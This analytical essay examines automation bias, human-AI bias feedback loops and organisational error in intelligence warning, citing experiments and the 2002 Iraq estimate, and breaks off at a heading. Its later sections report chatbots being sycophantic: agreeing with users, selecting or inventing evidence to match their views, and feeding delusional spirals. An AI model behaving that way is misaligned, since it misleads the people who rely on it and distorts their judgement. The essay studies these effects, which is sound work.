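Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the rest. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit.

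The study counted an automation-bias error when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate was on the wrong side too. This happened in 38 of 560 aided judgements, or about 7%. In 29 other cases, experts who had been on the wrong side moved to the correct side in line with correct advice. The AI therefore seems to have caused slightly more threshold errors than it corrected, even though it reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. In a warning office, a model could similarly improve estimates of enemy strength on average but push some of them to the wrong side of the threshold for raising an alert.

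No group judged the images twice without AI. Experts' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal anyway, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first judgement and 0.44 to the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one. Experts still moved towards poor advice, though they gave it less weight than good advice. There were 19 automation-bias errors in each condition, but their average size rose from 19 to 28 percentage points under time pressure. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, and participants relied on it more when they were confident in their aided answers. The study cannot show whether confidence led them to accept the advice or agreement with the advice made them confident.

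In a hiring experiment, people usually followed a biased model's recommendations. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that more than 500 people chose candidates for 16 occupations, either alone or with a simulated AI. The AI either was unbiased, favoured candidates by race in line with common stereotypes about the job, or favoured the opposite group. Without AI, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. That rose to 90.4% when the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs. When the AI went against the stereotypes and recommended non-white candidates, participants chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time.

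If people accept advice more readily when it fits a prior belief, the AI that followed the stereotypes should have had more influence. It did not, although common stereotypes are only a rough guide to what each participant believed. The model's bias seems to have replaced the participants' own preferences. This could be worse for an organisation than amplifying those preferences, because recruiters who follow the same model all lean the same way.

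The 90% and the 7% measure different things. The pathology figure is the share of all aided judgements in which an expert gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The hiring figure is the share of choices that matched the AI's racial preference. Race rather than merit drove the AI's recommendations, so the candidates' qualifications may have given people little reason to disagree. People probably defer less when the evidence plainly contradicts the advice.

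### Soldiers, civilians and enemy aircraft

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this on a national-security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew a lot.

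*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Only about half the rounds contained wrong advice, so the rates were higher when the advice was wrong, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and views and knowledge of AI.

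This is good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead on this task, but it does not show why. Their training may have helped. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, though practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar in between. Cadets also changed their answers less often than the public when the adviser was human, so they may have been generally more reluctant to change their minds.

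Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration, and it is a sensible habit. But in this experiment the description could not help cadets tell right advice from wrong, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of what they had said about testing.

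The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44% and 45%, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This comparison is doubtful. The percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, but only about half of those rounds had correct advice, so taken literally they mean that both groups refused correct advice about nine times in ten. The study may instead have counted participants as rejecting the advice when they were already right and had nothing to change. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests this, because it is close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

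Each cadet worked alone, with the evidence on the screen and no reviewer. The study therefore did not test a headquarters where one officer sees the image, another sees a summary and a third sees only a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. The organisation would then make the same mistakes even if none of its officers had automation bias. They suggest testing this with teams. The study's design also could not measure errors of omission.

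The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, which would make a real system useless. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a system succeed for months has less reason to check it, so cadets who did well in a twelve-minute survey might do worse after a year with a good model.

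### An experiment on two biases at once

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* comes closer to testing whether a person's bias and a model's bias reinforce each other. The human bias was base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common an outcome is. The model's bias came from class imbalance, meaning its training data contained far more examples of one outcome than of the others.

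The researchers recruited 48 people in the UK through an online platform and analysed the answers of 46. Participants read the symptoms of fictitious patients and decided whether each had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease, influenza as common and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. The symptoms could fit any of the three diseases, so a participant who used the base rates should have chosen colds most often and dengue least.

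One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data in which about nine in ten cases were dengue. The balanced model was right on 82% of new cases and the unbalanced one on 73%. On the training data, the unbalanced model scored 95% and the balanced one 83%, so an organisation that relied on those scores would have chosen the model that was less accurate on new cases.

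Each participant judged 60 cases with each model, in random order, and answered before and after seeing its advice. The researchers chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each model, so the two models appeared equally accurate. They measured how often participants switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often participants kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong.

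| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |
| Participants who relied mainly on themselves | 7 of 46 | 39 of 46 |

Most participants therefore relied too little on the unbalanced model, by the study's measure. The researchers suggest that people noticed how often it predicted dengue and began to ignore its predictions, even the correct ones.

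The unbalanced model still influenced participants' answers. Its advice raised the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about 58%, while the balanced model's advice lowered them by 21%. Participants' first answers, given before they saw the advice on each case, also changed over the 60 cases. They shifted towards dengue with the unbalanced model and away from dengue with the balanced one. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot have studied this kind of drift in experiments on repeated interaction.

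The researchers conclude that the two biases reinforced each other, but their design cannot show that the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. That would require comparing four conditions: neither bias, the human bias alone, the model's bias alone, and both. The researchers varied the model but measured people's base-rate neglect without varying it, so they had no condition in which people were free of it.

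The participants and the biased model were also biased towards different diseases. Before they saw any advice, participants chose dengue much less often than a cold, which suggests that they were taking its rarity into account. They showed base-rate neglect mainly by choosing influenza about as often as a cold. The biased model pushed them towards dengue, where they had shown little bias. The simplest reading is that the biased model introduced a new error, while the balanced model reduced one that participants were already making.

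The scoring is also a problem, because the diseases in the test cases did not follow the base rates in the instructions. The cases for the balanced model covered the three diseases evenly, and those for the unbalanced model included many more dengue patients. A participant who rejected a diagnosis of dengue because it hardly ever occurs in Europe was reasoning well, but the study marked the answer wrong if the invented patient had dengue. Some of the apparent under-reliance on the unbalanced model may therefore have been good use of base rates. A warning office could make the same mistake if it tested analysts on exercises full of attacks and then criticised them for doubting a model that predicted attacks too often.

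The statistical support for reinforcement is also weaker than it looks. The researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan, and they describe it as exploratory. Their regression did not account for differences between participants, so it treated thousands of answers from 46 people as independent, which usually makes results look more certain than they are. The finding that class imbalance changed how people relied on the model is firmer, because the researchers planned that test in advance and compared participants with themselves.

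### When a pair beats its better member

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to fall short on tasks that involved making a decision, but results were more promising on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

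Adding the AI usually improved the result when people were better alone, but adding a person usually made it worse when the AI was better alone. In one of the experiments, people classified images of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In a task on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the model is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the model's good advice as well as its bad advice.

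The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so the AI probably now does better alone on more tasks. That does not justify removing people from warning decisions. The meta-analysis covered tasks whose answers researchers could score, and a model that beats analysts on past cases may still fail when an enemy does something new. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, which Siddique cites, those who used AI on tasks beyond its abilities performed 19 percentage points worse than those who did not.

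### How a leading question fills a file

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what advice people would see. An analyst who can question a model freely has more influence over the answers, and her bias can affect them through the questions she asks, as von Felten's example about the political left and right suggested. Asking only for supporting evidence can do more damage when the model can search millions of records.

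Young Journalists Club (2026), an Iranian outlet openly hostile to the US military, reports a hypothetical example from Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command. It attributes the example to an interview published on the night of the US midterm elections. A soldier suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. He asks an AI system to find evidence that he is right. Within seconds it returns 15,000 items that appear to support him, but the house may still be the wrong target. The account is second-hand, but readers can check the reasoning without relying on it.

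The system in the example can reinforce the soldier's theory without inventing anything. If he asks for records that fit the theory, a system that does exactly what he asks will leave out the rest. Suppose the database holds 60,000 records about the house, the pickup and the people who visit, and a quarter of them are compatible with military use. The soldier sees 15,000 records in favour of his theory and none against it. The other 45,000 might include school runs, deliveries and a business registration for the pickup.

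Most of the 15,000 items would also be weak evidence. Suppose someone photographs a black pickup outside 30% of houses used by fighters and 25% of ordinary ones. A photograph of the pickup then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which hardly changes the odds. But 20 photographs, counted as independent evidence, would multiply the odds by about 38. If all 20 show the same pickup on the same street, most of that increase is unjustified. This is the same error as counting one report three times, on a much larger scale.

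A large number of results can also seem like stronger evidence than it is. The size of a 15,000-item file matters only if an innocent house would produce a much smaller file. In a heavily watched district, any house with a pickup outside might return thousands of matches. The file's size would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the soldier would learn little from it.

Language models can add their own bias through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If a model has inferred what the user hopes to find, it can turn even a neutral search into a search for supporting evidence. In GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the US military knows its systems are susceptible to sycophancy but does not yet have sufficient fixes. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may return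 leaders' own assumptions to them with the authority of objective analysis. Her article is an opinion piece, not a study, but the risk she describes requires only that a leader ask a leading question and that staff pass on the answer without the question. The soldier could expose much of the problem in his own case by running the same search on the house next door.

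## How does repeated exchange between people and models enlarge a small bias?

The soldier may base his next question on the file his search produced, and engineers may use his verdict on the house to train the next version of the system, as they could with the analyst's label at the rail yard. How much such a loop enlarges a bias depends mainly on how much of the bias carries over from one round to the next.

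### The arithmetic of a loop

A deliberately simple model, for illustration only, shows why:

bias next round = b + g × bias this round

If each round adds a new bias b and carries over a share g of the existing bias, the total settles at b/(1−g), where it no longer changes from one round to the next. Suppose a model overstates the chance that a brigade is about to move, and each round of training adds 2 percentage points to the error. If g is 0.5, the error is 2 points after the first round, 3 after the second and 3.5 after the third, and it eventually settles at 4. If g is 0.9, it settles at 20 points.

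If g is 1, the existing error persists in full and grows by 2 points every round. If g is above 1, each increase is larger than the one before. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the error cannot grow forever, but the estimate may be useless long before it stops.

g depends on how strongly the model reproduces the bias in its data and how much its output influences the data it learns from next. If a model shows 120% of the bias in its training labels, and the people who write the next labels adopt half of the model's bias, g is 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6.

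Small changes in g matter most when g is high. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the final error from 20 points to 10, the same reduction the office would get by halving the new bias. The error also takes longer to reach its full size when g is high. At 0.9, it is only 2 points after the first round and 13 after the tenth, so a test at launch would detect only a tenth of the final error.

Researchers have studied such loops in laboratories, simulations and public chatbots, but not in intelligence agencies. Their results show what can happen but do not give a value of g for a warning office.

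### How people pick up a model's bias

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested the exchange between people and models in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked happier or sadder overall, and their answers leaned slightly one way. The researchers trained a model on those answers, and its answers leaned further in the same direction. New participants who worked with the model then shifted their own judgements towards its bias.

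Biases grew significantly more when people interacted repeatedly with AI than when they interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to the models, which enlarged the biases they had learned, and partly to how people regard AI. Participants gave the same answers less weight when they believed a person had produced them. Many did not realise how much the AI had influenced them, so asking analysts would be an unreliable way to learn whether a model has changed their judgement.

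Accurate AI improved people's judgement in the same experiments. The same influence can therefore spread skill as well as bias, and an office that made its analysts ignore the model would avoid the bias but also lose the improvement.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Their experiments give good evidence that a bias can pass from people to a model and return to people stronger. Whether it would keep growing over many rounds of retraining depends on g. A bias that doubles in one round may still level off soon afterwards.

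Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) found related evidence with a different task in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. Across four experiments, they asked 782 people to choose character traits that fitted their first impressions of strangers' faces. Participants judged 24 faces alone, then 24 new ones with advice that they believed came from an AI. Earlier research had rated how strongly people associate each trait with men or women, so the researchers could measure each participant's gender bias before any advice.

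Advice that followed the stereotypes increased this bias, and advice that contradicted them reversed it. The contradicting advice had less influence, though it became more persuasive when GPT-3.5 explained it. In the hiring experiment described earlier, by contrast, the direction of the AI's bias made almost no difference. If Allan and colleagues' result also holds in warning work, g would be higher for a bias that analysts already share than for a correction to it. But the advice in their experiments did not depend on participants' choices, so the experiments tested only the machine-to-person half of the loop.

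People can also keep a model's bias after they stop using the model. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants did a fictitious medical task, classifying tissue samples by whether they had mostly dark or mostly light cells. A simulated AI that made systematic errors in one direction advised them on 60 samples, and they then classified 25 without it. In an earlier study with this task, Vicente and Matute had found that people kept making the AI's errors when they worked alone, although they could do the task well without help.

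The new experiments tested whether warnings would stop people from acquiring the AI's bias. In the first, some of the 175 students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. Emphasising the errors made students less likely to follow wrong advice and to acquire the bias. A general warning about AI error also helped in the second experiment. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people without it. An analyst who labels images with the model switched off may therefore still add the model's bias to the next training set.

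### Retraining on a model's own labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when some of the labels in a model's training set come from earlier versions of the model. People label an initial collection of data, and engineers train a model on it. In each later round, people label m new examples, the current model labels another k, and engineers train the next model on all the data collected so far.

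Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the danger with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the photographs shows which is which. A model that always chooses the more likely job labels every woman a nurse and is right 67% of the time, which is the best any method can do. If the model's labels then make up half of the collection, the share of nurses in the data rises from 67% to 83%. A model that assigned labels at random in the original proportions would keep the share at 67%, but it would be right only about 56% of the time.

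The same thing could happen to a warning database. Suppose two-thirds of ambiguous troop movements turn out to be exercises, and a model labels all of them "exercise". Each label is a reasonable guess. But if the database stores these guesses alongside an equal number of confirmed cases, 83% of its entries will be labelled as exercises. Analysts who reasonably use that figure as a base rate will be too slow to suspect preparations for an attack.

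Taori and Hashimoto proved that, under certain conditions, the added bias cannot exceed δ(m+k)/m, where people supply m of the new labels and the model supplies k. The term δ (delta) is the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. The formula has the same form as b/(1−g), with δ as the new bias b and the model's share of new labels, k/(m+k), as g. If the model supplies half of the new labels, the added bias is at most twice δ. If it supplies 90%, the limit is ten times δ. A steady supply of human labels therefore limits the added bias however long the loop runs, but the formula gives no limit when there are no human labels.

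In their experiments, bias remained stable in a simple image-classification test, but gender bias grew rapidly in a harder task, identifying what people in pictures were doing. A language model trained on its own text became more toxic and repetitive, though less so if it sampled words randomly than if it searched for the most probable text. Retraining made image classifiers more accurate but also more biased, so an office that tracked only accuracy would think the system was improving.

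The limit holds only if people keep labelling as they did at the start, uninfluenced by the model, and the model does not affect which examples arrive. A warning office could easily break both conditions. Analysts often see a score before they write a label, and after a high score the office may send a satellite back to the same yard. The formula also measures bias against the original human labels, so an error in those labels does not count as bias.

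### Looking where the records point

When a model decides where people look, even accurate records can mislead. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes Ensign and colleagues' simulation of predictive policing. Each day, software sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime, then uses their reports of the crimes they discover there to make its next prediction. Officers find more crime where they spend more time, so the software keeps sending them back. The simulated pattern of crime eventually became unrealistic compared with the historical records.

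In a simple hypothetical case, two border sectors have the same number of intrusions. A single patrol finds one intrusion a day wherever it goes, and software sends it to the sector with more recorded intrusions. If the northern sector starts with one extra record, the patrol goes north every day. Records never fade, so g is 1 and the gap between the sectors' records grows by one a day, reaching 101 after 100 days. Each record is accurate, but comparing the totals gives the wrong answer because nobody patrolled the south.

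Ensign and colleagues corrected the loop in their simulation by making officers less likely to return to a district as the crimes they discovered there were added to the data. Another method is to give each discovery less weight the more effort went into finding it. If the northern sector gets 90% of the patrols and the southern sector 10%, a discovery in the north should count one-ninth as much as a discovery in the south. This works only if the south gets some patrols, because otherwise there are no discoveries there to weight.

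Pedreschi and colleagues warn that there is little evidence about such loops outside simulations. Data from real platforms usually include what users chose but not what the software had recommended, and outsiders do not know how often companies retrain their systems. A good test would record the recommendation, the person's response and the retraining in every round. An intelligence agency could keep such records of its own systems more easily than an outside researcher could obtain them from a company.

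### Choosing reports for an analyst

Agencies want software to choose reports for analysts, who receive more than they can read. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) discusses a project at the US Laboratory for Analytic Sciences to produce a daily report for each worker, similar to the President's Daily Brief. The software would first have to select relevant items, including some that the analyst had not thought to search for. Computer scientists call this recommendation, and online shops and social media use it widely.

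Software cannot observe relevance directly, so existing systems mostly infer it from behaviour such as clicks and ratings. Suppose half of an analyst's feed is about armour, and she is 1.2 times as likely to open a report about armour as a report on another subject. If the software sets each week's mix to match the previous week's clicks, the ratio of armour to other reports grows by a factor of 1.2 every week. After ten weeks, armour makes up 86% of her feed, although her preference has not changed.

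Her interests may change too. Simulations usually assume that people come to prefer what they have already seen, and often find that users then read a narrower range of material. Stray also describes how the loop can spread through a group. People tend to click items near the top of a list, and many systems treat one person's click as a reason to show the item to others. In experiments with music, this turned initially random rankings into lasting hits. A team of analysts could similarly all read the same report because the first person in one morning happened to open it.

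Stray argues that a slower loop could be more serious. Analysts help decide what their agency collects, and what they read affects those decisions. An analyst whose feed is mostly about armour will ask for more images of depots, and those images will give the software more armour reports to recommend. Stray cites the former US intelligence officer Paul Pillar, who described how policymakers repeatedly asked the agencies about certain subjects before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The many reports that resulted made those subjects seem more important than they were. The KGB's search for signs of nuclear attack in the 1980s had a similar weakness, because officers abroad reported the signs that Moscow had told them to find.

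Stray considers several remedies. Analysts could adjust the software, but few users of existing systems change the settings, and people seldom notice their own confirmation bias. The software could show more varied reports, but reports that differ in subject or wording may still support the same conclusion. Analysts could also ask the software for evidence against their current view, which addresses the bias more directly.

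The main proposal is to judge the software by analytic quality instead of clicks. Reviewers would regularly score a sample of what it selects or writes. US agencies already have a suitable tool, the IC Rating Scale, which measures whether a report meets their official analytic standards. A second model could learn to predict those scores and help rank new reports, much as YouTube and Facebook use predicted survey answers. However, skilled reviewers are expensive and would produce far fewer scores than users produce clicks. The second model could also introduce bias if nobody kept checking it against new human ratings.

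This argument draws on research on commercial systems, and Stray did not test it in an agency. Even for commercial systems, Thorburn, in *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops*, finds mixed evidence for the first three, partly because almost every study defines them differently. Unlike people scrolling through social media, analysts have employers who set their questions and may require them to read certain reports, which would lower g. The loop into collection has no close equivalent on social media, so studies of social media are little help in estimating how strong it would be.

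### When a model agrees with its user

A loop can form within one conversation with a language model. A user states a view and the model supports it. The user treats the support as new evidence, states the view more firmly and receives more support. Dohnány and colleagues trace the psychological risks of chatbots to this kind of interaction between a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated the process with a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. In a version about warning, the user wants to know whether a brigade will deploy and starts by giving it a 50% chance. In fact it will not deploy. Each relevant report has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, so one report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5.

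In every round, the user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot sees two reports and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks between them at random. A sycophantic one gives whatever most supports the view she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. She must hear 12 more reports for that view than against it to become that sure.

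In Chandra and colleagues' study, an impartial chatbot almost never misled the user. One that was always sycophantic did so half the time, depending on which view the user had stated first. Sycophancy in only 10% of replies raised the rate significantly. The study also tested a chatbot that invented reports without regard to the user's view. It misled the user less often than the sycophantic one, which shows that agreement did harm beyond that of the invented reports.

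Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but did not remove it. Only 40% of reports support the false view, but the chance that at least one of two reports supports it is 64%. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can therefore support the user in 64% of its replies while she states the false view. She hears only real reports, yet on average they move her away from the truth. Retrieving and citing genuine documents prevents a system from inventing evidence, but not from selecting it in this way.

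Warning the user also helped but did not solve the problem. The simulated user could then estimate how sycophantic the chatbot was and discount its replies. False certainty became much rarer, but it remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user detected the pattern more easily. A chatbot that selected true facts misled a warned user more often than one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to notice. Chandra and colleagues' rates do not predict how often analysts would go wrong, because a real analyst can open the reports herself and the simulated user could not.

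### Testing agreement on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modelled a chatbot that draws its examples from what the user believes instead of from the world. Suppose 100 analysts choose between two explanations, and each gives the wrong one a probability of 30%. About 30 will mention the wrong explanation first. Each analyst then receives examples that fit the explanation they mentioned. In this model, the average probability given to the wrong explanation stays at 30%, but about 30 analysts become almost certain that it is right, and about 70 become almost certain of the correct one. Unbiased examples would gradually have brought all 100 to the correct explanation.

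Batista and Griffiths tested this idea on 557 people with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people think of something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another set of numbers, and the researchers varied how it chose each set.

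| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's ideas. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise participants but not which examples to choose, and 11.8% of the group found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered at least as much as flattery.

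Most people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but they knew they had not found it. In a warning office, that difference in awareness could matter more than the difference in success. An analyst who is unsure will ask for more collection, and her reviewer will have a reason to look again.

The evidence for an effect on confidence is stronger than the evidence for an effect on discovery. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could easily have been chance. The large gap between random examples and the ordinary chatbot is much less likely to be chance, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. People who saw random examples were also the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% in the confirming group). The ordinary chatbot's responses may not have been sycophancy, since Batista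 and Griffiths note that it might have treated a stated rule as a request for examples of that rule.

The puzzle was abstract, and a typical participant spent about five minutes on it. Longer conversations can go much further wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations in which users had developed delusions. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and they sometimes dismissed evidence against those ideas. These conversations had already gone badly, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, let alone professional analysis.

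Sycophancy can also create a loop between users and developers. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* found that sycophantic AI increased users' trust, preference and dependence. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so users who prefer agreement will tend to get more of it in the next version. An agency that trained its own model on analysts' ratings would face the same problem, and the analysts who rated the model highest might be the ones it had misled.

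### What stops a loop

The feedback loop between analyst and model weakens when it receives evidence that neither of them produced. The best evidence is an outcome that anyone can verify, but warning offices have few of these. When no attack follows a warning, the warning may have been wrong, or the enemy may have changed its plans because of it. Smaller facts are easier to check. Within days, someone can establish whether the vehicles at a rail yard are lorries and whether a brigade has left its old depot. Training the model on those facts, instead of on the analyst's label "preparation to deploy", would prevent it from returning her own judgement to her as a score.

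Random sampling provides evidence that nobody's expectations have selected. If the software filled a fifth of the analyst's feed with random reports from a pool split evenly between armour and other subjects, armour would settle at about 66% of the feed instead of continuing towards 100%. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Jiang and others in which a perfectly accurate recommender narrowed users' interests quickly, while more random choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing. Better prediction alone will not solve the problem, because software that predicts clicks perfectly will give the analyst what she already tends to open. Random reports take up reading time, and most will be irrelevant, so an office has to decide how much time it can spare for them.

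Human-only data serve a similar purpose in retraining. An office can set aside a collection that no model has labelled and add new human labels to it in every round, recording where each label came from. Vicente and Matute's results suggest that people who have worked with the model may reproduce its errors when they label data. People who have never used it are safer labellers, though they may be less skilled and will still have their own biases.

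A model's disagreement can interrupt a loop in conversation only if it depends on the evidence. A model that always contradicts the user is as uninformative as one that always agrees, because its reply is the same whether she is right or wrong. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people found the rule they were looking for about twice as often with random examples as with examples chosen to contradict them. An analyst might therefore learn more by asking for a random sample of the reports on a brigade, without mentioning her own view, than by asking the model to argue against her.

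## How do organisations turn a tentative judgement into an accepted fact?

A random sample of reports helps an analyst only if the reports still include the doubts of whoever first wrote them. Organisations tend to lose those doubts as a claim passes from office to office, often without anyone intending to mislead. A well-documented example is the US assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

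Two official inquiries examined the error in prewar intelligence on Iraq. According to Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that the main judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq follows individual claims from the first report to the finished estimate.

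### Building one judgement on another

The NIE's claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons rested mainly on satellite images of lorries. Some were "Samarra-type" tankers, a distinctive model that Iraq had regularly used in chemical shipments in the late 1980s and the 1991 Gulf War. Analysts saw these tankers at ammunition depots and inferred that the depots were moving chemical munitions. They took the large number of shipments to mean that Iraq had already issued chemical weapons to its forces, and from that they inferred that it had restarted production within the past year.

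This is layering. Each inference depended on the one before it, so if the tankers were carrying water, all three failed. Suppose, for illustration, that each inference had a 70% chance of being right if the previous one was. The chance that all three were right would then be only 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Yet the NIE stated without qualification that production had restarted. A few human sources and intercepts also supported that conclusion, though the WMD Commission found most of them weak.

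The estimate of Iraq's stockpile grew in a similar way. In 1999, analysts put it at 10 to 100 metric tons, mainly because Iraq's accounts of its old weapons did not add up. The NIE raised the range to 100 to 500 tons, using the top of the 1999 range as its minimum.

Analysts also carried confidence from one subject to another. A senior chemical-weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Then new reports described hidden biological weapons plants, and the analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The story of the hidden plants was fabricated, and it ended up supporting two of the NIE's main judgements.

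### More pictures, more lorries

Analysts believed that the shipments had increased from March 2002, which seemed to show that Iraq was adding to its stockpile. But the United States had changed what it photographed. Until 2000, satellite coverage of Iraq had mainly supported military operations in the no-fly zones. A study that year recommended moving coverage towards sites suspected of links to weapons of mass destruction. Imagery collection at those sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002. Expanded coverage of Baghdad and the suspect sites began in March 2002, the same month analysts started to see the new activity.

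The analysts did not know how much satellite coverage had grown or which sites it had added. More lorries could mean more activity at a site that satellites had photographed regularly for years, but some of the ammunition depots had no such record. The Al Musayyib barracks, one of the sites that mattered most to the judgement, also had none, because nobody had previously linked it to chemical or biological weapons.

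Suppose tankers visit a depot on one day in five throughout the year. If a satellite photographs the depot on five days a month, it will record an average of one visit a month. If it photographs the depot on 15 days a month, it will record an average of three. The number of sightings triples, but the share of images that show a tanker stays at 20%.

The Commission concluded only that the apparent increase "may have been due, at least in part" to extra collection, so Iraqi activity may also have risen. The evidence about what the lorries were doing is firmer. After the war, the agency responsible for satellite imagery re-examined its pictures of Al Musayyib alongside inspections and interviews, and concluded that the pictures showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. Of the 11 suspect sites, the Iraq Survey Group inspected in depth the two with the strongest signs of chemical shipments,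 and found no chemical munitions at either.

Officials suspected hidden weapons, so they ordered more photographs of suspect places, and the photographs then seemed to confirm the suspicion. The software that kept sending patrols to the northern border sector created the same kind of loop. Ordering the photographs was sensible, but the analysts also needed a record of when and where the satellites had taken pictures to turn their count of lorries into a rate.

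### How doubts disappeared on the way up

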